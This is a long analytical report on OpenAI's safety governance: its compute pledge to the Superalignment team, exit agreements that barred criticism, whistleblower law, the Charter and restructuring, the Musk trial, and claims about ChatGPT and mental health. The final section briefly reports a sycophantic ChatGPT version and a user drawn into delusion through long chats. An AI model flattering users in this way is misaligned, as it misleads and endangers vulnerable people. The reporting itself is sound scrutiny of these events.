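According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm instead of keeping them separate. Alignment researchers who work beside the people building new models may have more influence than a separate team would. Holmes still thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

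The pledge still stood after OpenAI closed the team, because the company had dedicated the computing power to a problem that remained unsolved. On the even schedule, about 16 of the 20 percentage points were still due. But the closure made the promise much harder to check. While the team existed, its members could compare their budget with the 20% and complain. After they moved to other parts of the company, OpenAI could decide for itself which of their projects still counted as superintelligence alignment.

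The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the promise on the narrow reading. Doing so would also take a smaller share of its computing power now, because the company has far more than it had in 2023. The fourth year, when most of the promised computing power would be due under the back-loaded schedule, began in July 2026.

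## Exit agreements that barred criticism of OpenAI

Some of the people who told Fortune about the Superalignment team's lack of computing power stayed anonymous because they feared losing their shares in OpenAI. Their fear was reasonable because, until late May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and told them they could lose their shares if they refused. The documents are public and OpenAI has admitted what they contained, so the allegation is confirmed. How much Altman knew is still disputed.

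### How the agreements worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in "units", a form of equity that vested over several years. These units often made up most of what an employee expected to earn. People at technology companies usually understand vested equity to be theirs even if they leave.

In an exit letter, OpenAI (2024) told departing employees that they had to sign a "release of claims agreement" within 60 days to keep their vested units. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue. The contract that OpenAI then sent, headed "General Release", contained such a promise but also several others:

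- **Non-disparagement.** The employee would not make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation".
- **Secrecy about the agreement.** The employee would "now and forever" keep its terms from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family. If one of them told anybody else, the employee was liable.
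- **Confidentiality.** The employee would not disclose proprietary information, which OpenAI defined broadly enough to include its "operational procedures, staffing, practices".

If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal fees. Disputes went to private arbitration, so the public might never have heard of one.

The promise not to disparage OpenAI could cover true statements, and it had no end date. An engineer who accurately told a newspaper that OpenAI had skipped a safety test could have broken it. The exceptions covered court orders, rights under labour law that nobody can sign away, and information given to government agencies, but not an ordinary conversation with a journalist about safety.

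The exit letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign the General Release, but the release became void if they did not sign it within seven. When one employee asked for another week to review the documents, an OpenAI representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days, according to emails obtained by Vox. Another employee was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

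In exchange, the employee kept the vested units and got nothing more. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". The exit letter cites a section of the agreements under which OpenAI had granted the units, and describes the condition for keeping them as signing a release of claims. OpenAI could argue that the equity had always come with this condition, but few people would have guessed that the release included a lifelong ban on criticism.

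### What OpenAI had said about openness

OpenAI's public statements about openness were general. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in 2019 that the company wanted "broad input" on the governance of AGI. In 2023 Altman said that no one person should be trusted with the company and that it was important that the board could fire him. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, compared these remarks with the exit agreements and concluded that OpenAI could not have cared very much about outside oversight.

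The criticism is fair, but neither man had promised that former staff could speak freely, so the agreements undercut what they said without making it false. OpenAI later told senators that in March 2024 it had introduced an "Integrity Line" for staff to raise concerns anonymously, including about AI safety. A company can sincerely want to hear its staff's complaints while trying to keep them from outsiders.

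OpenAI's statements after the agreements became public are easier to test, because they were about the agreements themselves.

### May 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, who would soon make the allegation about GPT-4 in Bing, resigned from OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as AGI approached. Because he refused to sign the exit agreement, he was free to speak publicly about leaving, and he said that refusing had meant giving up what would probably have been a huge sum of money.

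On 17 May, Piper reported in Vox that she had seen the agreement, and that even acknowledging that it existed would violate it. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so "if people do not sign a release or nondisparagement agreement when they exit". People close to the company told Piper that this was a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

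That reply was misleading at best. OpenAI may never have cancelled any equity, but it had been telling people in writing that they had to sign to keep it. The threat was effective, since most former employees gave in, according to Vox.

On 18 May, Altman acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He repeated that OpenAI had never used it and said it should never have been there. He called the episode one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running the company, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the provision dated from 2019. He wrote that "the team did catch this ~month ago" and took the blame for how long it had lasted.

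Vox published its second article on 22 May, with company documents signed by Altman, Kwon and other executives. It also reported that when one former employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI changed its approach and warned him in later documents that he would not be eligible for future "tender events". Because OpenAI was private, staff could not sell their units on a stock exchange and depended on tender offers, the occasional sales that the company organised. Anyone excluded from every sale would still own the equity but might never get any money for it.

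When asked about this, OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That addresses the concern about people who join competitors, but not the one about people who refuse to sign.

On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms or any promise not to recruit its staff, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. The company apologised for "only changing this language now". It made an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage each other, so Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees. OpenAI has not said how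 many people the exception covered.

OpenAI said it never cancelled anyone's equity, but Quartz reported that people who refused to sign the agreements forfeited theirs. These accounts are hard to reconcile, though Kokotajlo's case may explain the difference. He believed he had given up his equity, and had no reason to think otherwise until OpenAI said it would not enforce the provision.

### What the signatures prove

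Three documents matter most for Altman's denial and Kwon's apology:

| Document | What it provided | Who signed for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Company agreement for Aestas, LLC, one of the companies through which staff held their equity, April 2023 | Cancelled the units of anyone who left and did not sign a release of claims within 60 days | Altman |
| Exit letter, 2024 | Told the employee to sign the release within 60 days to keep vested units | Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people |
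| General Release, 2024 | Barred criticism, kept the terms secret and let OpenAI take back equity after a breach | Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer |

Altman signed OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) in three places, for the company's manager and on behalf of its members. The agreement gave OpenAI other ways to pressure former staff. OpenAI could remove a member if it judged in good faith that their continued membership was "materially adverse" to its interests, and reduce their units to zero. It could also decide who took part in tender offers.

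The signatures prove that Altman approved a document under which people could lose vested equity, but not that he had read the relevant clause, which is on page 51 of a long, technical contract. Chief executives often sign such documents on their lawyers' advice. Gizmodo reported that the leaked documents "suggest Altman did know", which is a slightly stronger claim than the signatures support.

The cancellation clause also contains nothing about criticism. It requires a release of claims in a form acceptable to the company, and the ban on disparagement appears in the General Release, which Lightcap signed. Altman could therefore have known that departing employees had to give up their right to sue without knowing that they also had to agree not to disparage the company. This doesn't help his denial much, because he said he had not known about the threat to equity, which is in the agreement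 he signed.

Kwon's position is weaker. The exit letter is short, and its sentence about vested units is in plain English. It is hard to see how Kwon, who was general counsel when he signed the letter, could have missed what that sentence meant. He wrote that his team had noticed the problem around April, but OpenAI told nobody outside the company then, and it released former staff only after Vox had published twice.

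The month's delay is also a better test of Altman's denial than his signature is. If anyone told him in April what the team had found, he knew before Piper's article and his statement was false, whatever he had read in 2023. Emails from those weeks would show whether anyone told him. Without them, outsiders cannot check the denial, and it remains disputed. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether the signed documents contradicted the denial.

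### The open letter of June 2024

Less than two weeks after OpenAI released its former staff from the ban on criticism, thirteen people published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. All six were current or former OpenAI employees, and they included every signatory who still worked there. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of an AI company to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

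The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets.
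4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded much of the first principle. The fourth asked for far more, because it would let an employee decide that the proper channels had failed and then publish company secrets. A company could reasonably worry that an employee would judge this badly or reveal something useful to an attacker. The signatories accepted part of this objection, agreeing that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists and should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They argued that without such a process, they could safely tell only the managers whose decisions worried them.

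OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep engaging with governments and civil society, according to Platformer. It did not commit to the four principles in that reply. Its staff hotline resembles the second principle, which also calls for an anonymous route to regulators and an independent organisation. A line run for the company's own staff does not provide that route.

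### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, a lawyer for "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to investigate OpenAI's agreements, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The SEC forbids anyone from impeding reports to it about possible breaches of securities law, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explained. The whistleblowers' law firm also cited laws on trade secrets and obstruction of justice, according to Whistleblower Network News.

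The complaint covered employment and severance agreements as well as exit terms. According to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower compensation. They also alleged that its non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC.

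The 2024 General Release supports only part of the whistleblowers' account. Under its terms, employees could still give information to a federal or state agency's investigation, the kind of exception the whistleblowers said was missing. They may have been relying on earlier versions or other contracts, but this can't be checked because the complaint's exhibits are not public.

The claim about compensation has more support. The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of what it collects in large cases, which gives people a reason to risk reporting. In the General Release, employees gave up "any monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued certain claims on their behalf. In another paragraph, they gave up recovery "from OpenAI" for taking part in an investigation. OpenAI could argue that an SEC award is neither of these, because the SEC pays it and brings the case on its own behalf. An employee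 with seven days to read the contract might not have noticed the difference.

The SEC has punished companies for such terms. In May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that let former staff take part in SEC investigations but barred them from receiving whistleblower money, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). The SEC can penalise a company even if it has agreed to correct the wording, as it did with the contractor KBR in 2015, in its first case under the rule.

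The SEC does not appear to have taken public action against OpenAI over the agreements since the complaint. The agency does not usually confirm or deny its investigations, so it may have investigated and closed the matter, or never opened a case. Whether the agreements broke the law is unresolved, although OpenAI's use of them is confirmed.

### Questions from Congress

Republican Senator Charles Grassley had obtained the whistleblowers' letter, and his staff spoke to OpenAI twice in July 2024 to request records. Grassley (2024) then asked Altman how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. Such requests would show that staff believed they needed consent. A count of zero would be harder to interpret, because people who are afraid to report a problem are also unlikely to ask permission.

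OpenAI gave its fullest public answer on 31 July, in Kwon's letter to the five senators who had written to Altman. He said the company had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees, without the exception for mutual agreements that it had announced in May. He added that the employee handbook prohibited retaliation and stated that staff could report to any government agency.

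Warren and Trahan followed up in the letter published by Senator Warren's office (2024), asking how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, what had come of them and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who made one. They also asked whether the handbook or a signed agreement prevailed if the two conflicted. A former employee worried about being sued would need to know this, because the company can revise its handbook policy, while the employee has already signed the agreement. OpenAI does not appear to have published answers to these questions.

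### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024 co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, but had come to see their routine use as conflicting with its mission. It had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June, about a week after OpenAI released its former staff from theirs.

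McCandlish said anyone who had signed such a clause was free to disclose it, and expressed regret that some agreements had been unclear about this. He also said Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

This admission confirms that the clauses existed. They were less coercive than OpenAI's if, as is usual with severance, employees received new money for signing rather than being allowed to keep equity they had already earned. But Anthropic's promise did not fully release former employees. One who wanted to criticise its lobbying or its treatment of staff would have had to guess whether the company would count that as a safety concern.

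### What the silence of former staff is worth

The agreements made former employees' silence weak evidence about OpenAI's safety work. If people who had seen a serious problem would have kept quiet anyway, their silence was about as likely whether or not there was a problem. Because of the secrecy clause, outsiders didn't know to discount that silence. Before May 2024, they might have reasoned that the safety work was probably in decent shape because dozens of people had left and few had complained.

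The exit agreements affect how to weigh the evidence about every other allegation against OpenAI from that period. Because the agreements barred criticism, a shortage of witnesses to the access flaws that Saunders described, or to the test of GPT-4 in India, is only weak evidence against those claims. The shortage does not support the claims either, because people with nothing to report would also have signed and kept quiet. Warm farewell messages also deserve somewhat less weight, at least from people who had signed.

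The agreements did not prevent all criticism. Jan Leike published his on 17 May, before OpenAI had released anyone from the terms, so either he had not signed or he was willing to take the risk. Since the release, former staff can say in general terms that they think OpenAI is unsafe, which makes their silence somewhat more informative than before. They still cannot freely give details, because they must protect proprietary information, which includes much of what an outsider would need to check a claim.

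### Whistleblower protection since 2024

The signatories of the open letter complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many AI risks were not yet regulated. Saunders told the Senate that insiders needed a clear point of contact and legal protection.

California has met part of this demand. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not use a contract to stop certain employees from telling officials or a manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the law itself. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law does not protect anyone who goes to the press, and it covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem may not be covered.

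Federal protection for whistleblowers depends on what they report. The SEC's rule helps only when the concern is a possible breach of securities law, such as misleading investors about safety. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. It became relevant to Anthropic's staff when the company went public.

In May 2025 Grassley introduced a broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, even if no law had been broken. It would also protect people who report security lapses that could let a foreign entity acquire the technology. Saunders's claim about GPT-4 might have qualified. The bill would also bar contracts that make staff give up these rights. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI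 Act since August 2026.

None of these measures gives staff the right to tell the public about a risk, which the open letter had asked for. Whether they can do so still depends largely on the companies. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers.

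## The OpenAI Charter and twelve former employees in court

Todor Markov, a researcher at OpenAI, lost trust in the company because of its exit agreements. In April 2025 he and eleven other former employees asked a federal judge to hear them in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They objected to a planned restructuring that would end the nonprofit's control of OpenAI's business. OpenAI's leaders had told staff and the public that this control held the company to its safety promises.

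### What the Charter promised

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that its mission was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe. It said its "primary fiduciary duty", meaning its duty to put another's interests before its own, was to humanity.

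The Charter's most unusual promise was that OpenAI would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

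Outsiders could probably tell whether OpenAI had stopped competing, but they couldn't tell whether it should have. The Charter does not say who decides whether a rival is careful enough or who estimates the rival's chances of success. OpenAI could avoid helping anyone by judging every rival unsafe, so the value of the promise depended on who made that judgement and whose interests they had to serve.

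### Nonprofit control as the guarantee

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise the billions it needed for computing power. In the announcement, quoted in *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI said that the nonprofit's board would control the new company and that investors' returns would be capped. All investors and employees would sign agreements that put the Charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

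The subsidiary's operating agreement similarly put the company's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit, according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. On paper, the directors could have ordered OpenAI to help a rival even if its investors lost everything.

OpenAI cited these arrangements as safeguards. In its February 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it listed the clause about assisting rivals and the cap on returns as ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. In May 2023, Altman told the Senate that the nonprofit "fully controlled" the subsidiary, that "binding legal commitments" capped profits, and that AGI technologies were reserved for the nonprofit to govern.

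### The former employees' brief

The twelve had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024. Most had held jobs in AI safety, alignment or policy, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). Besides Markov, they were Steven Adler, Rosie Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Jeffrey Wu. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed their amicus brief, a document in which people outside a case offer the judge information or arguments.

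The former employees said OpenAI had used nonprofit control to recruit people who worried about AI safety. Some had turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they believed the nonprofit's oversight would keep OpenAI ethical, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. They also said Altman called nonprofit governance critical at a company-wide meeting in late 2020, according to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025). Their account of what leaders told staff is believable because OpenAI was saying much the same in public.

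OpenAI had announced the restructuring plan in December 2024. Its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and fund charitable work in areas such as health and education.

The former employees argued that OpenAI could then "no longer credibly commit" to stop competing with a safer project. Shareholders would want it to race ahead just when the Charter called for it to stop, and might accept less safety work in exchange. This is a reasonable forecast about incentives, and it doesn't depend on any rival having already met the Charter's conditions. But nonprofit control had already proved fragile in November 2023, when Microsoft and employees with equity at stake helped Altman return after his dismissal.

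Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief, writing that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her resolve the legal issues. OpenAI had asked her to dismiss claims in the lawsuit, and at that stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Evidence from former staff was therefore of little use to her, and her refusal does not mean she doubted it. Because she refused the brief, OpenAI never had to answer it in court.

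### Markov's declaration

Markov added a three-page declaration of his own. It mixes things he saw at OpenAI with conclusions about why its leaders acted as they did:

| What Markov wrote | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| OpenAI presented the Charter as "the foundational document guiding all of our strategic decisions" | Observation, from his time as an employee |
| OpenAI made departing staff sign restrictive agreements to keep their equity | Fact, which company documents confirm |
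| Altman "had directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of those agreements | Inference, from documents with Altman's signature |
| Altman was probably also lying about other matters, such as his commitment to the Charter | Inference, from the supposed lie about the agreements |
| OpenAI used the Charter and mission "all along as a facade to manipulate its workforce and the public" | Inference about motive, from the agreements and the restructuring plan |

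The words "all along" are the hardest to support. OpenAI's leaders could have announced the December 2024 plan even if they had believed in the Charter in 2018 and compromised on it only later, when they needed more money.

Some evidence indicates that recruitment mattered from the start. In a 2015 email that Hedley and colleagues quote, Altman suggested that the technology could belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit" while staff received "startup-like compensation". Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA, told the newsletter Obsolete that emails released through Musk's lawsuit showed recruiting needs had driven the founders' reasoning. Even if the founders used the nonprofit promise to attract staff, they may also have meant it.

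Markov also wrote, in passages that Futurism quoted, that the Charter had provided "no real check" on OpenAI's growth. This is partly right. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman and used it, but they could not keep him out.

By the time he signed the declaration, Markov worked at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. But he told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity, so he would lose money if Musk won. He wrote on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk".

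### OpenAI's reply and the letter to the attorneys general

OpenAI did not respond directly to what the filing said about Altman. In a statement reported by Goldman, the company said "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere, and our mission will remain the same". It added that it was adopting the same structure as xAI and Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work".

The first part of this reply did not address the former employees' argument. They had said that the nonprofit would lose control, not that it would disappear, and a nonprofit can own shares in a company without controlling it.

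Whether OpenAI's mission changed depends on which texts one compares. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that the 2024 version had shrunk to a single sentence with no mention of safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, linked the removal of "safely" to the restructuring. But the short version is almost identical to the Charter's statement of the mission, which never included the word "safely", so the deletion is weak evidence that OpenAI had changed its purpose.

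The remark about Anthropic was true of Markov, at least. It was a reason to consider his motives, but it did not address the argument about control, which anyone could check against OpenAI's own announcements.

On 23 April 2025, more than 30 people, including former OpenAI employees, published a separate letter, *Not for Private Gain*. It was addressed to Attorneys General Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware. OpenAI needed approval from both because they enforce the duties of charities. Five of the brief's twelve signatories also signed the letter: Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry.

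Hedley and colleagues argued that the plan would change who could hold OpenAI to its mission. At the time, the attorneys general could sue the nonprofit's directors for neglecting that mission. Under the plan, only shareholders could sue the new corporation's directors over the balance between profit and public benefit, and shareholders would usually want more profit. The signatories also argued that no sale price could make up for the loss of control. They said it was as if a charity for the safe use of nuclear technology had sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

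They asked what had changed between May 2023, when Altman praised these safeguards to the Senate, and September 2024. OpenAI had said in a court filing that its unusual structure made it harder to attract investment and skilled staff. The signatories replied that OpenAI had accepted this disadvantage when it chose the structure. They argued that OpenAI had promised more than other companies and had benefited from the promise. They did not claim that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly.

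OpenAI answered with much the same statement, including the remark that some of the former employees worked at Anthropic. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the group behind the letter then pointed out that none of its former OpenAI signatories worked there. Markov had not signed the letter. OpenAI may have reused its earlier reply without checking the new signatories.

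### The restructuring of 2025

OpenAI was under financial pressure to restructure quickly. Obsolete, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI would have to return $20 billion of a recent $40 billion investment if it did not convert by the end of 2025.

In May 2025 OpenAI abandoned the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It completed the restructuring on 28 October. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it and the power to appoint and remove its directors. The two attorneys general allowed this on several conditions:

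- On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's safety and security committee can require safeguards or stop the release of a model.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

This was much closer than the original plan to what the former employees had wanted. The power to dismiss directors would not have been enough, because directors still have to weigh shareholders' interests while in office. The first condition removes that duty for decisions about safety. It is less clear how the condition applies to the Charter's promise about rivals. Ceasing to compete would be a safety measure, but it would also be the most expensive business decision OpenAI could make, and shareholders could argue that their interests should count.

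OpenAI removed the caps on investors' returns, and investors now hold ordinary shares. Altman had listed the caps among the safeguards in his Senate testimony.

OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in 2026. That April it published new principles that put more emphasis on the economic benefits of AI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission*. A report on Index.vn noted that the new document does not mention stepping aside for a rival. The omission makes it harder to know whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the Charter's promise to do so, though it doesn't cancel that promise.

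### What the trial decided

The trial began on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, alleged that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity". He wanted the court to remove both men, unwind the restructuring and order more than $130 billion repaid to the nonprofit, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

OpenAI's lawyers replied that its mission had not changed, that a nonprofit board still ran it and that Musk's donations had not committed it to remaining a nonprofit. They said Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit company and had sued only after founding a competitor. SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that OpenAI argued more broadly that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit forever. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, two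 law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with OpenAI's for-profit arm.

On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding at once and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

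The jury never reached the question of whether Altman and Brockman had breached a duty to the nonprofit's mission, as Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* noted. The judge said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding about when Musk knew enough to sue. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor, and Musk said nobody who had followed the case could doubt that the two men had stolen a charity, but the jury made neither finding.

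Neither the refusal of the brief nor the verdict decided whether OpenAI had misled its staff or the public, because both depended on other questions. Even a verdict for Musk might not have settled that, because his claims concerned a donor's gifts and who had profited from them. A researcher who joined OpenAI in 2020 because of something Altman said at a staff meeting would have had a different case.

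### Whether the earlier statements were false

Altman's description of OpenAI's structure in May 2023 appears to have been accurate at the time, and a later change in structure would not make it false. Even his critics Hedley and colleagues accepted most of it, listing nonprofit control, the caps and the promise about rivals as safeguards that still existed in April 2025.

OpenAI's promises are harder to judge. In 2019 it wrote that it was committed to its mission "legally and personally", "regardless of how the world evolves". Read strictly, this promise is about the mission and would allow a new structure. But OpenAI presented the structure as the reason to believe the promise, and Altman called the caps binding. The caps restricted investors, who gained when OpenAI removed the caps and had no reason to object. A senator who heard the word "binding" would probably not have expected that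 the caps could be gone within three years.

Showing that OpenAI never meant to keep these safeguards would require evidence from the time when it was advertising them, such as a plan to drop the caps once it had hired enough people. The trial exhibits might contain such evidence, since they included hundreds of pages of private emails, messages and meeting notes, as well as Brockman's diaries. The jurors did not have to weigh them for that purpose because they decided the case on its timing, so Markov's claim of a facade remains unproven. Someone who turned down a job at Google because of the nonprofit and the caps could still fairly complain that OpenAI had kept only one of the two, even if its leaders were sincere when they hired him.

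## OpenAI's claim to have reduced mental health risks in ChatGPT

Steven Adler was one of the twelve former employees who warned the court about OpenAI's restructuring in April 2025. Six months later he challenged the company over ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were already using. Altman had said it was now safe enough for OpenAI to loosen its rules, and Adler asked for the evidence.

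### What Altman announced

On 14 October 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, making it less useful and enjoyable for many users without such problems. He said the company had now "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases", according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*. He also promised "erotica for verified adults" from around December, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to film ratings (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

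Altman said the problem had been mitigated and gave that as his reason for relaxing the rules, so most readers would have taken him to mean that the serious danger was over. "Mitigate" can also mean only to reduce. In that sense, his statement would be true if ChatGPT had become somewhat better at handling people in distress, but a slight improvement would not justify relaxing the rules.

### What Adler knew and what he inferred

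Adler replied in a *New York Times* essay at the end of October, which DT Next's *Moral hazard* reprinted in shortened form. In spring 2021, when he led OpenAI's product safety team, he found that a customer's role-playing game was using OpenAI's models to produce a great deal of sexual material, some of it involving children or violence. Either the players or the model would start it. By one analysis, more than 30% of players' conversations were explicitly sexual.

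After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models. According to Adler, the staff worried about users who were intensely attached to a chatbot or already unwell, and the staff had no tools for managing that risk. He says they had no objection to erotica itself.

Adler witnessed the reasons for the ban first-hand, but that was before ChatGPT existed. He spent four years at OpenAI, and his departure became public in January 2025, according to *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025). He therefore had no inside view of the flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released and withdrew that spring, or of the tests behind Altman's October statement.

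For those events, Adler relied on OpenAI's own admissions, lawsuits and interviews with psychiatrists. OpenAI had acknowledged that it did not test the spring version for flattery, a check that Adler said costs less than $10 in computing power. Wilkins reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Adler also read the long chat logs of Allan Brooks, a Canadian father who became convinced that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. The logs are good evidence of how badly one conversation went, but they can't show how common such conversations were or whether they continued after OpenAI changed the model.

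Adler argued that the public had little reason to believe the problem was solved. He did not say that Altman had lied, and he wrote that he believed OpenAI wanted its products to be safe. He wanted OpenAI to publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do for other harms. Part of his allegation is easy to check, because anyone can look at what OpenAI had published, but an outsider would find it much harder to establish whether the risks had fallen.

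### How many users showed signs of distress

On 27 October, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated what share of its weekly users showed signs of three kinds of trouble. Altman had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. Together, these figures give approximate numbers of people:

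| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Calculation | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 800 million × 0.0007 | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 800 million × 0.0015 | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 800 million × 0.0015 | 1.2 million |

The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The numbers are also less exact than they look. OpenAI said it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of such rare cases. If its system wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 users for psychosis or mania, about 400,000 of the 560,000 people counted would be false alarms. The system will also have missed people whose symptoms did not appear in what they typed.

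None of these figures shows that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Among 800 million people, some would be psychotic or suicidal in any week, whatever software they used.

Adler, quoted by Deepfake Watch, objected that OpenAI had published the figures "without comparison to rates from the past few months". He was right that they cannot show an improvement. If 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning in October, the share in April might have been 0.3%, which would support Altman's statement, or 0.1%, which would count against it.

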